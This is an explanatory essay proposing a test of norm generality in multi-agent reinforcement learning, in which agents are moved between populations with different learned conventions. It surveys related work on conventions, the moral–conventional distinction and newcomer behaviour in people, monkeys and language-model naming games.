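# Moving agents between populations with different learned conventions as a test of norm generality

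## The test in outline and the ideas it needs

Groups of learning agents that train separately in the same simulated environment often settle on different rules for dealing with one another. Some of these rules are arbitrary, such as which side to pass on, and some prevent harm. The two kinds are hard to tell apart within one group because every member follows both. One proposed way to distinguish them is to move an agent into a group with different conventions and observe which rules it keeps and which it replaces with local ones. The idea belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error alongside one another. It also draws on philosophical work on convention and research on social norms. Published experiments have covered most parts of the test, but no published study appears to have run all of it.

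### Two groups of foragers

Suppose ten agents collect berries in a simulated orchard with narrow paths. Two agents that meet head-on collide unless both keep left or both keep right, and a collision reduces both agents' rewards. The orchard also has a shortcut across a bank of loose stones. An agent that takes it reaches the best bushes sooner and loses nothing, but it dislodges stones that injure whoever is picking below.

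Researchers raise two groups of agents in separate copies of this orchard. One group learns to pass on the left and the other on the right, and both stay off the shortcut. The researchers then move an agent from the left-passing group (its home population) to the right-passing group (the host population), where it replaces one member. This move has four possible outcomes.

| | Newcomer still passes on the left | Newcomer changes to the right |
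|---|---|---|
| **Stays off the shortcut** | It carries all its rules everywhere, or it cannot adapt | Harm avoidance is general, the passing side is local |
| **Takes the shortcut** | Harm avoidance depended on the home group, the passing habit did not | Neither rule outlasted the move |

The test's hypothesis, in the upper right cell, is that harm avoidance transfers and conventions adapt. Some psychologists have reported a similar division in people, called the moral–conventional distinction, but others have disputed it. Whether the hypothesis holds for trained agents is an open question, and either part could fail without the other.

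Researchers have to look at both parts, because two very simple agents would each do well on one of them. An agent whose behaviour never changes stays off the shortcut whatever the residents do, but it also keeps colliding with residents who pass on the right. Only the collisions show that its good conduct is part of a general rigidity. An agent that copies its neighbours moves to the right at once, but it has no rule of its own about the shortcut. In the case described, it would stay off the shortcut anyway because the residents do. To detect this, researchers need a variant in which the residents take the shortcut, or a part of the orchard where the newcomer never sees a resident choose. The test then gives two figures, a retention rate for harm avoidance and an adoption rate for the host's conventions.

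### Agents, policies and games

A learning agent is usually a neural network that receives observations, chooses actions and collects a numerical reward. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, in small steps towards behaviour that brings in more reward over time. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) built a foraging game of roughly the kind needed for this test. Their agents see only the raw pixels around them and are not told what a berry or a path is. They can move, turn and fire a "punishing beam" at one another, and a berry is worth 4 points.

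The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, define a policy as a probability distribution over an agent's next action, given the whole history of what that agent has seen and done. The history matters for the test because it lets an agent respond to other agents it has interacted with in the last few minutes, even if its weights never change again.

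With several learners the orchard becomes a game in the mathematical sense. It has a set of states *S*, each player *i* sees part of the current state and chooses from a set of actions *Aⁱ*, and the joint choice determines both the next state and everyone's reward:

*rⁱ* : *S* × *A*¹ × … × *Aᴺ* → ℝ

An agent's reward depends on what all the others do. A policy that earns a high reward among left-passers may earn a low one among right-passers, even though the paths, bushes and stones haven't moved. Researchers would therefore keep the orchard identical across the two groups. If only the other players' policies change, any change in the newcomer's behavior must come from that difference. Leibo and colleagues hold the physical environment fixed for the same purpose in Melting Pot, a suite of tests with unfamiliar partners.

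### Equilibria and conventions

A small payoff table summarizes the meeting on the path. In each cell, the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. Here there are two equilibria in which agents always keep to one side, either all left or all right, and the payoffs favour neither.

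In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) observed learning agents divide in this way. Ten agents moved about a grid of roads, earning 1 point for each destination reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Over 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent from one run earned less when placed among nine from a run with the opposite convention than it had in its original group. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two conventions incompatible when combining one player's policy from the first with the other players' policies from the second does not produce an equilibrium. Their experiment is the closest to the foraging case, but it had no shortcut and no harm rule, so it bears only on which side agents pass on.

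Some equilibria can be better than others. In the same paper, two agents could each collect plants, worth 1 point, or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Agents that learned in the ordinary way did not settle on the stag in any run. If one population hunts stags and another collects plants, the hunters are better off, so a newcomer that keeps trying to hunt is not just following an arbitrary habit. For the part of the test that concerns conventions, researchers need alternatives that work about equally well.

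That requirement comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account of convention, which *Convention for One* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis took a convention to be an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem that perpetuates itself because nobody has reason to depart from it while the others conform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition as follows. Everyone in the population conforms, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences as the others over the possible outcomes. Everyone also prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do, and would have felt the same about some alternative regularity. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

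Taken literally, the definition would exclude most trained networks, because it is unclear whether they expect or know anything in the required sense. Tyler Burge, one of Lewis's critics, offers a way round this. He imagined an isolated people who believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they still speak it by convention, because the arbitrariness lies in their situation and not in what they think about it. In that spirit, the test defines a convention as a regularity that agents follow because others do, where a different regularity would have served as well. Training runs can provide evidence of this without any guess about the agents' beliefs. They may also show that arbitrariness comes in degrees, as some later philosophers hold. If 19 out of 20 runs ended in left-passing, something about the orchard or the learning method would be favouring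 the left.

Some arbitrary habits belong to an individual rather than a group. *Convention for One* describes a man who always uses the same door of his chicken coop in winter, so that the snow on the way there stays trampled. He is coordinating with his past and future self. A forager might likewise always start at the same gate. Continuing to do so after the move would not be a failure to adapt, because the host population has no rule about gates.

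A newcomer's earnings are therefore a poor guide to what happened. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out that when partners change in the cooperative card game Hanabi and the score falls, an observer can infer that some convention existed, but not what it was or where in the game the players used it. In the orchard, then, researchers would have to record which side the agents take at every meeting.

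### Norms, sanctions and two sorts of rule

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) uses "norms" to mean a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which social pressure typically keeps in place. Sanctions are the penalties or refusals with which members respond to a breach, ranging from disapproving looks through gossip and exclusion to violence. A newcomer to a community has to work out what its norms are, who each one applies to and what happens when someone breaks it.

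A convention need not be a norm. Lewis thought conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one frustrates what others expect and prefer, and they respond with reproach or distrust. Margaret Gilbert replied that this need not happen, since rational agents could keep a convention going without ever enforcing it. For example, the risk of collision could be enough to keep every agent passing on the left without any punishment.

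The shortcut, by contrast, benefits the agent that takes it and harms others, so an agent that maximises its own reward will take it unless somebody penalises it for doing so or the designers build other agents' welfare into its reward. Köster and colleagues gave their agents a beam for punishing one another. An agent that ate a forbidden berry was marked by a change of colour that the others could see. Firing the beam took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target, but hitting a marked agent also earned the user 35. Agents therefore gained 15 points by punishing an offender and lost 20 by punishing anyone else.

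*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from silly ones. A rule is important if one agent's compliance directly benefits another agent, as with a speed limit, and silly if it has no direct material effect on anyone else, as with a rule about covering one's head in public. Silly rules can still mean a lot to the people who keep them. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men spend hours a day making arrows, smoke even the feathers and carry far more arrows than they use. On nine foraging trips in one season, they took 402 arrows and shot 9. One man who makes his arrows too long and decorates them with bright feathers is mocked and lives apart from village life.

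In this test, a harm rule is a norm against an act that lowers another's welfare whatever the group's conventions are, so not every important rule counts. The stones, for example, injure the agents below whether the orchard's convention is to pass on the left or on the right.

The passing side fits neither label neatly. It is arbitrary before a group settles on it, but afterwards a breach causes collisions, so the rule is not silly in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' sense. This complicates the foraging case, because an agent with a general aversion to hurting others would have a reason to switch from left to right when it joins a group that passes on the right. The switch could therefore come from either harm avoidance or adaptation. A truly silly rule in the host population, such as a taboo on eating a harmless blue berry, would separate the two, since nobody suffers directly when the newcomer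 eats one.

Agents may not draw the distinction unaided. In one of Köster and colleagues' conditions, the group had one taboo on a poisonous berry and another on a harmless one. Eating either berry brought the same mark and the same penalty, but the poison took effect only 100 time steps later, when it cut the value of each further berry from 4 points to 1. An agent that has not connected the berry with the delayed loss has no reason to treat the two taboos as different kinds of rule. The agents in the orchard might similarly learn that taking the shortcut leads to a beam without learning anything about the agents below. The analogy is imperfect because the poison hurts the eater and not a bystander, which makes that taboo important in the paper's terms but not a harm rule. It is easier to establish whether a newcomer injures its hosts. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues,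 2022) suggests measuring the residents' average reward to see whether it falls when unfamiliar agents arrive.

### Frozen weights or continued learning

Researchers can move an agent in two ways, and the results would mean different things. They can freeze its weights, so that it adapts only through what it observes and remembers during an episode (one run of the game), or they can let it keep training in the host population.

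Melting Pot uses frozen agents. In some of its scenarios, residents outnumber the agents under test, partly to test whether a visitor can observe the residents' conventions and act on them "without retraining". *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that can adapt in this way. They solve new tasks by conditioning on their history of observations and actions while their parameters stay fixed.

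The ability depends on how the agent was trained. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other though both do better if neither does. Half of an agent's games were against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, and the agent was not told which it faced. Agents trained against the random strategies learned to identify an opponent and settle on the best reply within a single game of 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues argue that agents have no incentive to learn this without varied opponents. A forager that has only ever met left-passers may therefore keep left among right-passers because its training never rewarded noticing how others pass. The upper left cell of the table would then be weak evidence about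 how general its rules are.

The same experiments give a reason to freeze the residents too. A new agent that trained against a frozen but adaptable one learned to extort it by steering its adaptation towards unfair cooperation. Residents that keep learning could shape a newcomer in a similar way, and researchers would then no longer be measuring the newcomer's response to a settled convention.

An agent can sometimes gain a lot from memory without any change to its weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 109 tasks in four persistent environments, including a code repository and a database. Its average success rate was 28.8% with no memory of earlier tasks, 49.4% with the best method of keeping past attempts in its context, and 51.6% when reinforcement learning also updated its weights. The tasks were practical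 and did not involve learning social rules, so the results show only that memory can provide most of the improvement in some settings. Relying on memory also often led the model to skip inspecting and checking the task in front of it. A newcomer with the same weakness might apply what it remembered of one path to another where it did not hold.

Continued training puts harm avoidance at greater risk. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that a weight update that helps with one task can hurt performance on others, so an agent learning to keep right could lose its avoidance of the shortcut. If nobody in the host population punishes the shortcut and the agent's reward counts only its own berries, enough further training should teach it to cross the stones, however firmly it refrained on arrival. Enough training should also teach almost any agent to keep right. For an agent that is still learning, the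 informative result is therefore how quickly each rule changes, because a single observation at the end of training could miss the difference.

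## The generality question in studies of people and animals

Psychologists have asked people a version of the orchard question since the 1970s. An interviewer describes a breach of a rule and asks whether the same act would be all right in another place, or if the person in charge allowed it. The participants themselves don't change groups. Their answers provide the main evidence for the moral–conventional distinction and much of the evidence against it.

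### Turiel's questions

The psychologist Elliot Turiel devised the method to settle a disagreement with his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, about when children begin to separate morality from custom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kohlberg held that children up to the age of about six think an act is wrong because it tends to bring punishment, and that they make the distinction only later. Turiel thought they made it much earlier. To show this, he needed a test of which kind of judgment a child was making, so he took criteria from philosophers' attempts to define morality and turned each into a question that a small child could answer. R. M. Hare had argued that moral rules must be universalizable, which Turiel took to mean that they apply to everyone in similar circumstances. Alan Gewirth had argued that institutional practices cannot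 release anyone from a moral obligation.

In studies in Turiel's tradition, an interviewer tells a short story, perhaps about a pupil who pushes another off a swing or one who comes to school in pyjamas, and then asks about it. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) sets out the questions and the answers these researchers expect.

| Probe | Typical question | Expected answer for a harmful act | Expected answer for a breach of convention |
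|---|---|---|---|
| Permissibility | Is it all right to do this? | No | No |
| Seriousness | How bad is it? | Very bad | Less bad |
| Authority | What if the teacher said there was no rule against it? | Still wrong | All right |
| Generality | What about another school or another country? | Still wrong | May be all right |
| Justification | Why is it wrong? | It hurts someone, or is unfair | There is a rule, or it disrupts the class |

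Researchers classify children's judgments mainly by their answers to the authority and generality questions. If a child says that pushing is wrong, would be wrong without a rule and would be wrong at other schools too, researchers class the judgment as moral. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, many studies used this format with clear-cut cases such as hitting, stealing, chewing gum in class and calling a teacher by her first name. The answers overwhelmingly matched Turiel's prediction, and most children drew the distinction by their fourth birthday. Later research extended the authority question to God. PsyPost's *Children deny that God can change fundamental moral principles, study finds* reports that children from the age of four consistently denied that even God could turn a wrong act into a right one.

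In an early study, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1976) sent pairs of researchers to ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California, where the children were three to five years old. When somebody broke a rule, one researcher recorded what happened while the other questioned a child who had seen it. A judge who did not know the hypothesis then classified events as moral if they caused an injury, a loss or some other injustice, and as conventional if they upset the social order, such as making a mess or jumping rope indoors. The researchers counted a child as seeing a moral breach if the child said the act would be wrong even without a rule. The child's view agreed with the judge's for 43 of the 46 events on which a child had been interviewed, or 93%.

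Nucci and Turiel's preliminary results, from 98 events at four of the schools, also suggest where children get the distinction. A child responded to 82.5% of moral breaches. That child was almost always the victim, and about two thirds of these responses were emotional, including crying and angry commands. In 46 of 50 breaches of convention, only an adult responded, usually with a command or a request. Adults reacted about equally strongly to both kinds of breach (average intensity scores were 1.42 for moral and 1.45 for conventional). Children could therefore hardly have learned the difference from how strongly adults reacted, but they could have learned it from the victims. Köster and colleagues' foraging agents had no comparable help in telling their two taboos apart. Agents in the orchard would need some sign of the injuries below in their observations or rewards.

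### Harm that people excuse

Almost all the harmful acts in these studies were things children do at school, even when the respondents were psychopathic murderers in prison. Kelly and colleagues suspected that people would respond differently to more adult forms of harm. Their online "Four Minute Morality Survey" drew complete responses from 1,635 adults with an average age of 28, about 16% of whom lived outside the United States. Each person read one of nine pairs of scenarios, in one of two orders. After each scenario they said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. In one pair, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch. One scenario is set in 2004 and the other 300 years ago, when whipping was common and legal.

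Two of the pairs moved a harmful act to another time or place, and six varied whether an authority had forbidden it. The last concerned people who eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals, a practice that harms nobody but that the researchers expected to disgust respondents.

| Act | Share who said it was OK | Share who said it was OK after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Whipping a sailor | In 2004: about 10% | 300 years ago: about 50% |
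| Slavery | American South: 7% | Ancient Greece and Rome: 11% |
| Abusing military trainees | Forbidden: 9% | Not forbidden: 58% |
| Hitting | Forbidden: 14% | Not forbidden: 52% |
| Spanking a pupil | Forbidden: 5% | Not forbidden: 44% |
| Whipping a sailor | Forbidden: 6% | Not forbidden: 22% |
| Abusing prisoners | Forbidden: 1% | Not forbidden: 15% |
| Pulling hair | Forbidden: 4% | Not forbidden: 14% |
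| Eating dead relatives | Northern California: 56% | Foreign cultures: 74% |

*On the Morality of Harm*, in which Stich, Fessler and Kelly later defended the survey, gives the rounded figures for whipping in different centuries. Except for the funeral scenario, which involves no harm, every difference in the table goes against the idea that people think harm is wrong everywhere and regardless of what an authority says. But the differences vary greatly in size, and the one for slavery is only four percentage points. In four of the six authority pairs, most respondents still condemned the act when nobody had forbidden it. The order of the two scenarios also affected the answers in most of the pairs, and Kelly and colleagues could not explain why.

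These percentages can be turned into something like the retention rate in the orchard test. Of the people who condemned pulling hair under a ban, as many as 90% may have still condemned it without one. For the abuse of trainees, the figure was at most 46%. If trained agents' retention rates vary as much from act to act, testing a single harmful act, such as taking the shortcut, would provide only weak evidence about harm avoidance in general.

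The authority pairs have a further complication, because a sergeant who abuses trainees against orders both injures people and disobeys his superiors. Withdrawing the order removes the disobedience, so part of the change in people's answers may have little to do with how they see the injury. Stich and colleagues used this deliberately. They were testing the claim that people treat *any* harmful act they think wrong as wrong everywhere, so they looked for acts that people might condemn for some other reason. The orchard has the same ambiguity if the residents punish agents that take the shortcut, and only moving agents to a population that didn't use the beam would resolve it.

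Kelly and colleagues asked whether the earlier results were specific to schoolyard harm. Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, replies that this does not seem to explain their data, because two of their own scenarios were schoolyard cases and gave similar results. Whether respondents thought the harm was justified may matter more. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009), in *The morality of harm*, repeated part of the survey and proposed a narrower rule, that people treat a harmful act as wrong everywhere if they think it involves injustice or violates someone's rights. Someone who believes that rough training saves soldiers' lives may see neither. In their replication, 16% of respondents condemned whipping in one century and accepted it in the other, compared with 41% in the original survey. The results for the trainees were identical in both surveys.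 Stich and colleagues suggest that the differences may be due to the new samples being only a fifth or a sixth as large.

Stich and colleagues also argue that the narrower rule explains less than it seems to. Some rights depend on local law. At the time, a 15-year-old could hold a driving licence in New Zealand but not in India, and New Zealand's parliament could have raised the age. If Sousa and colleagues mean only rights that hold everywhere and that no authority can remove, their rule predicts little more than that people answer consistently, since someone who believes that a right holds everywhere will say that violating it is wrong everywhere. Researchers who work with agents can avoid this circularity because they build the environment and can define a harmful act by the injury it causes, without asking whether anyone considers it unjust.

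That definition ignores good reasons for causing harm. In Nucci and Turiel's *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, virtually all respondents between about 7 and 17 said that unprovoked hitting was wrong, but at least half of those in every age group accepted hitting back in self-defence. If the first child hit out because they couldn't control their emotions, 90% or more said that hitting back was wrong. The same children's judgments changed with the circumstances, though their general view of hitting may not have changed. Similarly, a newcomer that injures a resident who attacked it first may be following the rule it learned at home. The host population should therefore have different conventions from the home population, but its members should be as similar as possible in how dangerous they are.

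Cross-cultural research has asked about harms that are harder to excuse. In *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) defend their earlier study of seven societies, five of them small-scale. Participants judged seven acts, including a rape and a man's unprovoked assault on his wife, on a five-point scale from "Extremely good" to "Extremely bad". They then judged each act again as if it had happened long ago or far away, or as if an important person had approved of it. The researchers expected condemnation to weaken in all three cases, on the theory that moral judgment evolved to help people manage their standing in their own community.

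Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalysed the answers and found that few people had changed their minds about whether an act was wrong. Depending on the society and the question, between 77% and 98% of responses that had called an act bad or extremely bad still did so. Fessler and colleagues replied that their theory predicts weaker condemnation and does not require acceptance. People who lowered their rating outnumbered those who raised it by more than four to one when an authority approved, nine to one for distant times and eleven to one for distant places. Some of this imbalance may come from the scale, since a person who began at "Extremely bad" could only move down. But when Fessler and colleagues reduced the answers to "bad" and "not bad", they still found the predicted weakening across the whole sample and in all but one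 of the individual societies. Both sides can be right about the data, since most people still call serious, unjustified harm wrong wherever it happens, while a minority condemn it less when it is remote or has official approval.

### Harmless acts that people condemn

Other critics of the distinction, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, argued that Turiel's definition of morality "does not travel well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), because people outside the West treat many more kinds of act as moral offences. In Shweder's research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, for example, Hindu informants considered it a grave wrong for a widow to eat fish.

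Kelly and colleagues review several results of this kind. In 1993, Haidt and two co-workers reported that people of low socioeconomic status in Brazil and the United States judged it a serious moral offence to clean a toilet with the national flag, even in private, or for a man to masturbate with a dead chicken. In a 1987 study by the psychologist Mordecai Nisan, children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave most of the "moral" answers to every breach described to them. The breaches included mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name, which is a standard example of a mere convention in Turiel's research.

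The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that people can also answer the authority and generality questions differently for the same act. He asked Americans about disgusting breaches of table manners. Children said that such acts were serious, would be wrong whatever an authority said and would be wrong elsewhere too. College students agreed on the first two points but did not extend the rule to other places. Nichols proposed that strong negative feelings lead people to treat a rule as moral. In the funeral scenario in Kelly and colleagues' survey, more people accepted the practice abroad than in California, which counts against part of this proposal. The students' answers suggest that one test should not be substituted for another in the orchard, since an agent might keep a rule when its home population stops enforcing it but drop the rule among strangers.

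Defenders of the link between harm and morality reply that the people in these studies may not regard the acts as harmless. On this reading, Shweder's informants believed that a widow who ate fish would injure her dead husband's spirit. Royzman et al. (2011) cite their own earlier finding about spitting at the dinner table and incest between siblings, which researchers usually treat as harmless. Respondents who saw some harm in these acts were the most likely to moralise them, and perceived harm predicted the answers better than negative feeling did. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* extends the idea to moral judgment in general and lists claims of harm behind campaigns against vaccination, pornography and reading Harry Potter.

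This reply preserves the connection between harm and generality, but it makes harm depend on what the person judging believes, so an outside observer can't say in advance which rules should still apply after a move. A Brazilian respondent who thinks misusing the flag wrongs the nation would carry that rule abroad for the same reason as the rule against hitting. A trained agent could make a comparable mistake without any beliefs about spirits or nations. If its home population punished eating blue berries as severely as injuring others, it might avoid both acts wherever it went, and its low adoption rate would reflect how the rules were taught rather than a general inability to adapt.

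### When a convention determines what is harmful

Driving on the wrong side of the road, like passing on the wrong side in the orchard, is dangerous only because of a convention, and it does not fit either column of Turiel's table. An adult asked about driving on the left in France will probably say that it is very serious and that someone could die, which are the answers expected for harm. But the same adult will also give the answers expected for a convention, agreeing that driving on the left is fine in Britain and that a government can change the side, as Sweden's did in 1967.

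One solution is to separate the local rule from a more general one behind it. Reichlin (2024), in *The Domain of Morality*, defends the moral–conventional distinction and describes moral norms as applying to people elsewhere "in relevantly similar circumstances". A road where everyone drives on the left is not relevantly similar to one where everyone drives on the right. A French driver who switches to the left at Dover therefore drops the local rule in order to keep following the general rule against endangering people. Reichlin treats some dress codes in a similar way. Going without a tie is normally a matter of taste, but in a club where the other members would take it as disrespect, it becomes a matter of how one treats people.

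The philosopher Benoît Dubreuil doubts that this separation can be made cleanly. He argues that the social context shapes what people expect, sets the baseline from which they measure gains and losses, and helps observers judge whether anyone was harmed and how seriously. Suppose that one population of foragers leaves each bush to the agent that found it, and another lets anyone pick anywhere. Picking from a bush that another agent found is the same physical act in both populations, but it causes the finder a loss only in the first, where the finder could count on having the berries.

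Dubreuil's argument has less force against the loose stones. A falling stone injures the agent below under any convention, because injury is measured against that agent's condition before the stone fell. Reichlin makes a related reply to the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who thinks the universal ban on harm is empty because every culture permits some harm, for instance to criminals or enemies. Reichlin answers that all societies forbid gratuitous harm and always require a special reason for harming members of one's own group. The clearest harms for the test are therefore physical ones that serve no accepted purpose. Harms that consist in disappointing others' expectations will vary with the conventions researchers are trying to change.

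A more recent theory from artificial intelligence research starts with convention and leaves harm out of its basic definitions. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Unlike Lewis's, this definition doesn't require the pattern to solve a coordination problem. They define a sanction as any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, and call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, widespread among strangers, encourages it or discourages its opposite.

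By these definitions, a ban on dislodging stones and a ban on eating blue berries are norms in the same sense if the group customarily punishes violations of both. Leibo and colleagues add that what communities find appropriate is often arbitrary, and that shared standards help people with conflicting aims to live together but can also stabilise bad behaviour. People or agents may still treat the two bans differently, but the difference would have to come from something other than their being norms, such as concern for the injured. An agent that had learned only to follow local patterns of approval would drop both bans in a population that enforced neither, whereas Turiel's account suggests that an agent would keep the ban on dislodging stones.

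### What newcomers do

People have almost nothing to lose by answering a survey. Fessler and colleagues acknowledge that pointing to a place on a scale is very different from condemning a neighbour, and they think people's judgments would be more parochial if they had something to lose by making them. The questions are also about other people's conduct. A person can believe that an act is wrong everywhere and still do it, and the same gap between answers and actions remains when researchers put the questions to a language model.

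A move also changes who might be harmed. Reichlin notes that small communities tend to apply even their basic norms only to their own members, although contact with outsiders can change this. An agent that has learned not to injure the nine others it trained with could likewise show no restraint towards strangers. Its harm avoidance would then fail in the new population even though it had never depended on the home population's conventions.

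Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) simulated a new social group without moving anyone. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, they asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would react to 17 breaches of social norms, such as swearing at a daycare centre. Participants could do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid the offender or make a derogatory remark. At first, they chose to do nothing in about 73% of cases. They then guessed how other people had reacted to 22 different breaches and saw the real answers, which the researchers had selected so that 15 of the 22 showed the same kind of punishment. When asked about the original 17 breaches again, participants chose that punishment more often than before.

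The participants had thus learned a general way of responding and applied it to cases where they hadn't seen anyone else react. This is closer to what a newcomer needs than copying a single act. Still, they only reported what they would do, 293 of the 314 were women, and the experiment was about how people enforce norms, not whether they obey them. A moved agent could adopt the host population's way of punishing but keep its own rules about what deserves punishment, so researchers would need to record the two separately.

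In 2013, Erica van de Waal and colleagues reported what wild vervet monkeys ate after moving between groups with different learned food preferences. Each group had learned to avoid one of two colours of maize because it tasted bitter, and the avoided colour differed between groups. Months later, the researchers offered both colours without the bitter taste. Infants that had never encountered either food ate the colour their mothers ate. Males that migrated to a group with the opposite preference switched to eating the local colour, giving up a preference they had formed through their own experience.

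The vervet result gives qualified support to the half of the hypothesis in which conventions adapt. Unlike passing on a path, choosing maize by colour is not a coordination problem, because a monkey that eats the unpopular colour does not collide with anyone. The migrants may also have treated the residents' choice as information about which food was good to eat. Eating either colour harmed no other monkey, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a migrant would have kept a rule against harm.

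Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel's 2007 study of United Nations diplomats in New York examines a rule that is closer to one that protects other people. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity meant that the city could not make diplomats pay for parking violations. Diplomats from countries that rank high on surveys of corruption accumulated significantly more unpaid violations than others. All the diplomats lived in the same city under the same parking rules, so the difference suggests that they brought standards of conduct from home and kept acting on them when the city could not enforce the local rule. In 2002 the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98%.

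Parking rules are partly arbitrary and partly protect other people. Where the city paints a loading zone is largely arbitrary, but a car that blocks it inconveniences others, and one that blocks a fire hydrant could endanger them. The study therefore cannot separate a failure to adopt a local convention from a disregard for other people. The diplomats were also not randomly assigned to their home countries, so differences other than national norms may have contributed. The fall in 2002 is easier to interpret. It shows how quickly a penalty can change what newcomers do. The penalty also hid differences in motive, because once offenders stood to lose their plates, diplomats had the same reason to park legally whether or not they cared about blocking the street, and their parking records no longer showed which of them cared.

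## Raising populations with different conventions and checking that they differ

Researchers who train agents can raise the home and host populations themselves and repeat the process until the groups suit the test, whereas Fisman and Miguel could not choose where their diplomats grew up. The groups should follow different conventions but otherwise be alike. Getting them to differ is fairly easy in some settings and nearly impossible in others, and comparing their scores is not enough to confirm how they differ.

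### How identical groups come to differ

Suppose a share *p* of the agents a forager meets on the path keep left. Each successful pass earns 1 point, so keeping left earns *p* points per meeting on average and keeping right earns 1 − *p*. Keeping left is better when *p* is above one half. At exactly one half, both sides earn the same, but this balance doesn't last.

The agents start with random weights, so at first they choose left or right with nearly equal probability. By chance, five of the nine others that a forager meets might keep left. Keeping left then earns it 0.56 points per meeting and keeping right 0.44, so training makes it slightly more likely to keep left. That raises *p* for the agents it meets, which increases their reward for keeping left. By the time *p* reaches 0.9, keeping left earns nine times as much as keeping right. With a different random seed, the number that fixes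 the starting weights and the chance events of a run, more agents may keep right at first, and the same process then leads the group to keep right. This is probably how Lerer and Peysakhovich's drivers came to divide.

The process is slower and messier when agents want different things. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), 24 agents share a field of 685 berry plants in five colours, none of them forbidden as in the taboo-berry game. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, so everyone eats more if the group replants the field in a single colour. But an agent earns 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In one long run, 11 agents preferred red, and groups of 5, 4 and 4 had other favourites. Each group began by planting its own colour. Later the agents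 that preferred blue, and then those that preferred yellow, learned to plant red, although fewer than half of the agents preferred red.

The agents never completed the change, because once about 58% of the plants shared a colour, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. Köster and colleagues therefore treat convention as a matter of degree. They compare the mix of colours in the field with the mix they would expect if every agent followed its own taste (46%, 21%, 17% and 17% for this population). The further the field is from that mix, the more the group's behaviour depends on convention.

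In the same experiments, when four groups of equal size competed, the colour that the researchers had made brighter became the common one. This suggests that an experimenter could raise a red-planting population and a blue-planting one by brightening a different berry in each, then restore equal brightness and check that both conventions survive. It would be better to give all the agents the same tastes, because an agent that keeps planting red after a move may simply like red. In a version where every colour was worth the same to everyone, the agents still concentrated their planting on fewer colours.

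These agents were also poor at changing conventions quickly. In another version, the researchers drew the 24 players for each episode at random from 12 networks with different colour preferences, so the most popular colour varied between episodes. The agents did not learn to adjust to the group they were in. Training in varied groups therefore doesn't guarantee that a frozen agent will adapt after a move.

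### Naming games among language models

Language models can settle on a convention within a few dozen interactions each, without further training. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step they picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from the same ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents saw their last five interactions in their prompts but weren't told that they belonged to a group. For three of the four models, the groups had agreed on one name by round 15, with 24 interactions per round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 names.

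In a version with only two names, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 repeated a name that had just succeeded 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. A name with a small early lead succeeds more often, so more agents keep it.

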